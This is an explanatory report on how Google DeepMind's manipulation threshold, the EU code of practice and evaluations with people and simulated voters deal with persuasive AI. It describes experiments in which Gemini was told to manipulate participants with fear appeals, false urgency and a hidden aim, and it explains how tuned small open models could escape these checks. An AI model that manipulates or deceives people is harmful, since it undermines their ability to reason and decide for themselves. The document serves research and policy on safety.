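Anthropic's rules limit the methods a campaign may use with Claude. Google DeepMind applies a similar distinction between persuasion and manipulation to a model's abilities. In September 2025, it defined a level of manipulative ability at which a model would need extra safeguards before release. The threshold covers harmful manipulation but not honest persuasion. In the company's experiments, however, Gemini changed about as many political opinions when instructed not to deceive people as when instructed to manipulate them. Through its code of practice, the European Union also asks developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Neither the code nor the threshold is likely to cover a small open model that someone has tuned to persuade.

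### Judging the method as well as the result

The thinking behind the threshold goes back to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes outcome harms from process harms. An outcome harm is a bad result, such as an eating disorder that begins after a chatbot persuades someone to diet. A process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves. Honest persuasion can lead to an outcome harm alone, but manipulation always causes process harm.

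AI companies had mostly written rules about outcomes, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend adding rules about methods, because a developer often can't predict the outcome. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is underweight. People agree more widely that a method such as gaslighting is wrong, and a developer can look for it in a model's answers before release.

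The researchers sort the methods into six groups, which they call mechanisms, and rank them by the risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Using a human name, simulating emotions | Intermediate |
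| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with whatever the user believes | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Selecting facts, setting defaults | Intermediate |
| Personalization | Adapting to a user's views or personality | Lower |

Personalization ranks lowest because choosing the reasons that matter to a listener is a normal part of honest argument, though it can also make fearmongering or deception more effective.

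A developer could then deal with each mechanism separately. Testers would try to provoke one technique at a time, and their results could help train a classifier to recognize it. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Such classifiers could block manipulative answers or lower the model's reward for them during training. El-Sayed and colleagues also discuss instructing a model not to manipulate, but consider this fragile. Training on human ratings also has a weakness, because raters may not notice manipulation and may even prefer it when it is flattering.

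The same conversation can contain both honest persuasion and manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites sound research and also shames the client.

### The threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels," abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities are strong enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts," and if this could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

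Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still new. The 2025 text does not give a number for a substantial change, list the high-stakes contexts, or specify whether a swayed election would count as severe harm.

The company runs what it calls early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a critical level. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set with the aim of catching a model before it reaches the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely, with outside experts if necessary. A company representative said the new tests for manipulation include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

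If a model reached the critical level, Google DeepMind could continue developing it. Before releasing it, the company would need a safety case (a written argument that safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level) and approval from an internal governance body. The safeguards might include further training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts and checks on users' identities. The framework also recommends protecting the model from theft, but not at the highest level of security, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself in other ways.

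Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the same wording for manipulation and recommends somewhat stronger protection against theft. It also adds lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, so that safeguards begin earlier, but not for manipulation. Even so, the company has gone further than OpenAI, which has set no level at which it would withhold a model because of manipulation.

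Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical levels, including for manipulation. This conclusion is about the model's ability, not how readily it tries to persuade people on harmful topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Gemini had become more willing to make such attempts.

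### The experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods behind the Gemini 3 Pro results, along with more detailed findings. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investing and health supplements. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read the slanted information cards. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The researchers instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative techniques with half of these people. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

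The policy questions included police use of facial recognition and, in the United States, federal funding for public broadcasting. At the end, participants could agree to sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group. They learned only afterwards that the groups were fictitious. The table combines the policy results for all three countries, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal | Information cards |
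|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Other participants whose view became much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both versions of Gemini clearly outperformed the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. The instructions to manipulate made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes.

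The instructions to manipulate did change how Gemini argued. The researchers used another model to check every message for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of messages when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the goal. On policy questions, then, Gemini was little or no more persuasive when it used these techniques more than three times as often.

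People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations do not show which techniques work, because Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because the model that checked the messages correctly judged 95 percent of clear examples but only 57 percent of a harder set.

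The eight techniques leave out two that matter a great deal in politics, the selective use of facts and hiding the aim of the conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues had listed the first, and the second made a large difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Both versions of Gemini hid their aim, so even the one given only a goal doesn't represent honest persuasion.

A model trained to avoid all eight techniques might still change nearly as many political opinions as it did before. The training would still be an improvement for anyone who objects to manipulation in itself, but it would do little to reduce the model's effect on an election.

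The results differed by topic. In the investment experiments, 65 percent of people changed sides when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 62 percent when it had only the goal, compared with 35 percent for the cards. The manipulative instructions made a clear difference on health supplements, where 55 percent changed sides, compared with 41 percent with the goal alone and 46 percent with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it less engaging. The results also differed by country, with those from India differing significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on one topic in one country could therefore miss a danger on other topics or in other countries.

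These measurements are also difficult to connect to the threshold. The threshold refers to manipulative ability, but the experiments count every change of belief, whatever caused it. If a future model changed far more minds, Google DeepMind would have to decide how much of the effect was manipulation. The count of techniques would not settle this, because it was barely related to the effect on policy opinions.

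### The European code

In the European Union, companies do not decide entirely on their own whether to test for manipulation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

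The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions the danger to democratic processes. It lists persuasion as one possible means, alongside deception and personalized targeting. This makes it broader than Google DeepMind's threshold. The code might cover a campaign chatbot that used only true facts but distorted the views of enough people, although it does not explain when an argument becomes a distortion.

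Akbulut and colleagues note that the code and the AI Act both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. For instance, the Act bans certain manipulative AI practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The researchers argue that tests before release also need to examine the model's methods, because its behavior is what a developer can reliably observe at that stage.

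A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and assess the four risks before it puts an advanced model on the EU market. It must define measurable levels of risk, explain which levels it would accept and add safeguards where necessary. It must also send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office, keep monitoring the model after release and report serious incidents. Google DeepMind's threshold fits this structure, but it is hard to measure because it doesn't include a number.

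Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that never assessed manipulation would now be taking a legal risk. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a company that ran a weak test, because the code does not say how large an effect on people's beliefs is unacceptable.

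### Simulated voters

Google DeepMind needed more than 10,000 participants to study one model. Having one model try to persuade another is cheaper. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models, and one of its tests had a model try to change another model's vote. The lab places models in green, yellow or red zones. For persuasion and manipulation, most of the 18 were in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. None was in the red zone, which would mean suspending development or release. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores in this area.

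With simulated voters, a developer can test every new version of a model in thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. Researchers can also run tests that would be unethical with real people. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations, where they could give Gemini more hostile instructions because no human participant would read its messages.

However, the success rate in such a test does not measure the share of real voters who would change their minds. If a simulated voter switches candidates in 60 percent of conversations, that may be partly because its training made it agreeable. It also has no party loyalty, no friends to consult and no contact with the other side, all of which could help a real voter resist persuasion.

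Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with real ones in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked participants for their opinion after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The others changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then partly changed back. Ordinary language models playing the participant did not reproduce this behavior well. A model acting as judge gave them about 64 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people.

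The researchers then built a simulator that tracks several related beliefs and updates the probability of each after every message. It scored 81, but the judge was a language model, so the score shows only that a model rated the simulated conversations as humanlike. The researchers also found that changing the simulator changed which leading models ranked as the most persuasive. A developer using the wrong simulator could therefore release the more persuasive of two models, believing it was the safer one.

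Simulation can change the persuader's behavior too. When Gemini was told to manipulate, it used at least one of the eight techniques in 64.5 percent of messages to simulated people, about twice the rate with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated people respond differently.

These tests are still useful for finding conversations in which a model becomes manipulative, or for a first comparison between two versions of it. To use them as a measure of persuasion, a developer would have to run some of the same conversations with people and check that the two sets of results agree, and in Anthropic's 2024 study they did not agree well.

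### Small open models

Most of a developer's safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can use it without monitoring or identity checks. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that people may also be able to remove the safeguards built into the model. The British experiments with 19 models suggest that people can make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

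A threshold like Google DeepMind's would probably not catch such a model. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it, so a small model with a similar effect on people presumably wouldn't either. The timing is also a problem, because the developer tests the model before release and somebody else tunes it to persuade afterwards. Google DeepMind says it tries to test models with the kinds of additions that others are likely to build, which would help if those additions included training for persuasion.

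The European rules would miss it for a different reason: training it takes too little computation. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, or 7 percent of the threshold. Tuning it to persuade would add very little. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model was dangerous.

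Google DeepMind's threshold could also restrict releases less as persuasive open models spread. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If a similar model with few safeguards is already available, releasing another adds little danger. This reasoning makes sense for any single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The company itself says some of its measures will do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

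Shanghai AI Lab's results show that this problem already exists. The lab evaluated 13 open models and five closed ones. Most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, so at least five of the yellow models were open. The lab recommends controlled release for yellow models, but no one can control the release of a model that people have already downloaded.

Before releasing an open model, a developer could train a copy to be as persuasive as possible, test it on people and keep the model closed if the effect was too large. OpenAI's 2023 framework similarly included testing versions tuned for misuse. After release, the remaining controls apply to the people who use the model. The AI Act's ban on manipulative practices has no minimum model size, but authorities would have to find the person operating the model and show that significant harm was likely. That person would also have to get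 voters to talk to the model, and social networks, phone companies and advertising services may notice the attempt even though they can't see the model.
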